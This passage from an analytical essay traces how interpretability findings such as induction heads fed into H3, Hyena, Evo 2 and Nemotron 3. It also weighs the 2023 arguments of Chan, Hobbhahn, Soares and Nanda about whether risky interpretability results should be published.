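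Hyena has been used outside language. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025) introduces StripedHyena 2, which mixes Hyena-type layers with attention. Evo 2, a family of models trained on DNA, uses this design. It suits genomes because they are very long strings from a tiny alphabet. The largest Evo 2 model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on more than 9 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D approximation, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, some seven times as many as GPT-3's.

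The design was still in use in July 2026, when *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) compared it with full Transformers on DNA at a billion parameters. The Transformers diverged at the first learning rate, so the researchers cut it to a tenth. The Transformers may have done better at a rate between the two.

Chan's claim therefore needs a qualification, because although H3 and Hyena did not last in language models, an architecture partly built on H3 now runs at very large scale. It is unclear how much credit interpretability deserves for that. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, says H3 was the first to close most of the gap with attention, and that its remaining limitation was the fixed dynamics that Mamba removed. The survey also traces later, faster software for these layers back to FlashConv,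 which the H3 group wrote for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Fu and colleagues took associative recall from earlier work, so they might have found the same weakness without Olsson's paper. I think induction heads gave researchers a useful test and a reason to care about it, and that these designs came somewhat sooner as a result.

### Newer cases

Evo 2 and Nemotron 3 come closest to being cases from 2025 or 2026 in which interpretability changed a large pre-training recipe. In both, the interpretability finding dates from 2022 and reached the recipe through at least one intermediate architecture. No developer is publicly known to have changed a large recipe because of a newer finding, but closed companies disclose little about their recipes and may have done so privately.

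*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* continued the approach in 2024, connecting scores on small synthetic tasks, including recall from context, to how hybrid designs scale. Such tests could make it more routine to go from a mechanism to a design, since a designer could screen many candidates on tiny models before training a few larger ones.

One recent project borrowed in the opposite direction. Guide Labs, a start-up, trains models to be interpretable from the beginning, and it applied the methods of scaling laws to the result. Its recipe labels the pre-training data with more than 33,000 concepts. A special module then splits the model's internal signal into labelled concepts, concepts the model discovers for itself, and a remainder. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) fits four measures of interpretability with

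measure = limit ± (A ÷ P^α + B ÷ D^β)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately, and more text brought the learned concepts closer to their human labels. When the company trained an 8-billion-parameter model, three of the four measures came out close to forecasts from much smaller models and the fourth was better than forecast.

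These are a company's claims about its own product, at a modest scale. Unlike in the cases above, Guide Labs changed the recipe to make the model easier to understand, not to lower its loss. To adopt the recipe for a large model, a developer would need to know how much the extra constraints would increase the loss. A scaling law could predict this increase with little compute.

### Whether to publish

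Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher, wrote the April 2023 post that recommended showing risky interpretability work to a few trusted people first. They described three ways such work could advance capabilities. A finding could improve models directly, it could prompt someone else's idea, as with H3, or interpretability tools could let developers see sooner whether a change to a model had worked. They expected a few findings to have most of the effect, so a series of harmless papers would give little assurance that the next one was safe. Nobody can withdraw a finding once it is online. They saw very little risk in routine results, such as a description of one more circuit.

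Their advice works only if researchers can recognise the risky results. Kaplan's rule for dividing a compute budget would have been easy to recognise, because it was advice to developers. The work on induction heads would have been much harder to recognise, because the part Fu and colleagues used was little more than the description of a task.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a longer-term argument in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Soares supported the research and guessed in 2023 that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. Secrecy at that stage would slow a field that needed to grow, but Soares expected that a field successful enough to help humanity survive would first find serious capability improvements, and would have to stop publishing in time. Soares proposed a network across organisations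 whose members would share findings with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

The history of scaling laws suggests that stopping publication in time would be difficult. OpenAI would have had to keep the laws private before GPT-3 showed how useful they were, and by then Irving had already taken the case for scaling to DeepMind. One reply to Soares argued that software tools improve because thousands of people use, criticise and modify them, so secrecy would do more harm than Soares allowed if the goal is good tools instead of one great insight. The commenter would rather have capabilities six months further ahead after five years, with everyone able to look inside their models, than slower progress without the tools. Another commenter expected developers to turn to interpretability for ideas as models become more expensive and trial and error becomes harder. μP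 fits that prediction, since it appealed to developers as a way to avoid expensive tuning of large models. But scaling laws make small experiments more informative, which keeps trial and error affordable.

Some people reject the distinction between safe and risky findings because they believe any tool good enough for safety would also advance capabilities. One of them held that useful understanding would mean being able to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, with no training. Anyone who could do that would know a great deal about making models better, particularly since developers found today's architectures largely by guesswork and probably left much room for improvement. The same researcher compared the field to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs, and thought it would take years after publication to see whether an insight had helped safety or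 capabilities more.

Scaling laws are a poor test of this view, because developers used them to build more capable models while hardly understanding why the laws held. Most methods that constrain networks to make them more interpretable have made them perform worse, which is evidence against the view. Its defenders can answer that these methods simplify a network instead of explaining it.

Neel Nanda, one of the main contributors to the work on induction heads, gave more weight to the growth of the field. Nanda thought that interpretability had so far done little for capabilities or safety because researchers were not yet good at it, and that barriers to sharing would keep them from improving. Nanda was concerned about direct effects like those of induction heads, but thought that worrying about every indirect effect would paralyse people. Nanda considered it more important to choose research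 that aims at understanding, and to avoid a culture that rewards making models better. Others added that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, publishing should speed up interpretability proportionally more.

A critic drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance, arguing that if capabilities work is easier and has more people, those people will find most of the uses of any finding that serves both. One reply was that another method adds little when a goal is easy to reach, while a single workable approach to a hard problem can be worth a lot. The reply has some force, but developers already had many ways to lower the loss in 2022 and still adopted Chinchilla's rule within about a year.

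All these people agreed in 2023 that interpretability had done little for capabilities, so the small number of cases since then doesn't support one view over another. They disagree about what will happen if interpretability becomes much better, and there is no evidence about that yet.

### How much one success can tell us

People who argue from scaling laws chose the example because it succeeded. It shows that research aimed at understanding can become training practice, but it is very little evidence of how often that happens. A fair estimate would also count the research that developers ignored. That count would include the kernel theory of wide networks, most explanations of scaling exponents and the local learning coefficient, none of which is publicly known to have determined a setting in a large run. Even so, it is hard to separate the research developers used from the research they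 ignored, because Yang and Hu arrived at μP partly by working out what the kernel theory got wrong.

The interpretability cases are too few to correct for this. H3 and Hyena came from overlapping groups that used similar tests, so they are closer to one case than two. Even if they were independent and both had failed, a success rate of 78% would produce two failures about 5% of the time, so the data would rule out almost nothing. If Nemotron 3 counts as a late success for H3, the record changes from no successes to one out of two.

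Rare, large effects make the problem worse. Suppose that one interpretability paper in 200 brought capabilities forward by eight months, about as much as the corrected Chinchilla gain, and the rest had no effect. The average paper would then bring them forward by a little over a day. Someone who looked at 100 papers would have a 61% chance of seeing no harm. Finding no harm in a sample is therefore compatible with a substantial average effect, which is Hobbhahn and Chan's point about a few findings dominating the total.

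Reporting distorts the count in both directions. Researchers may credit interpretability to give a paper a better introduction, and companies may use a finding without saying so.

The analogy is more useful for predicting which findings developers will adopt than how many. A result with all four properties can spread quickly whatever its authors intended, while one without them has to wait for someone to build something on it. Induction heads took more than three years to reach Nemotron 3 that way. Among current interpretability work, methods for choosing training data are the most likely to spread quickly. A sign of this would be a set of data weights, derived from a network's internal structure, that lowers the pre-training loss of a billion-parameter model below a well-tuned baseline and saves more compute than it took to find.
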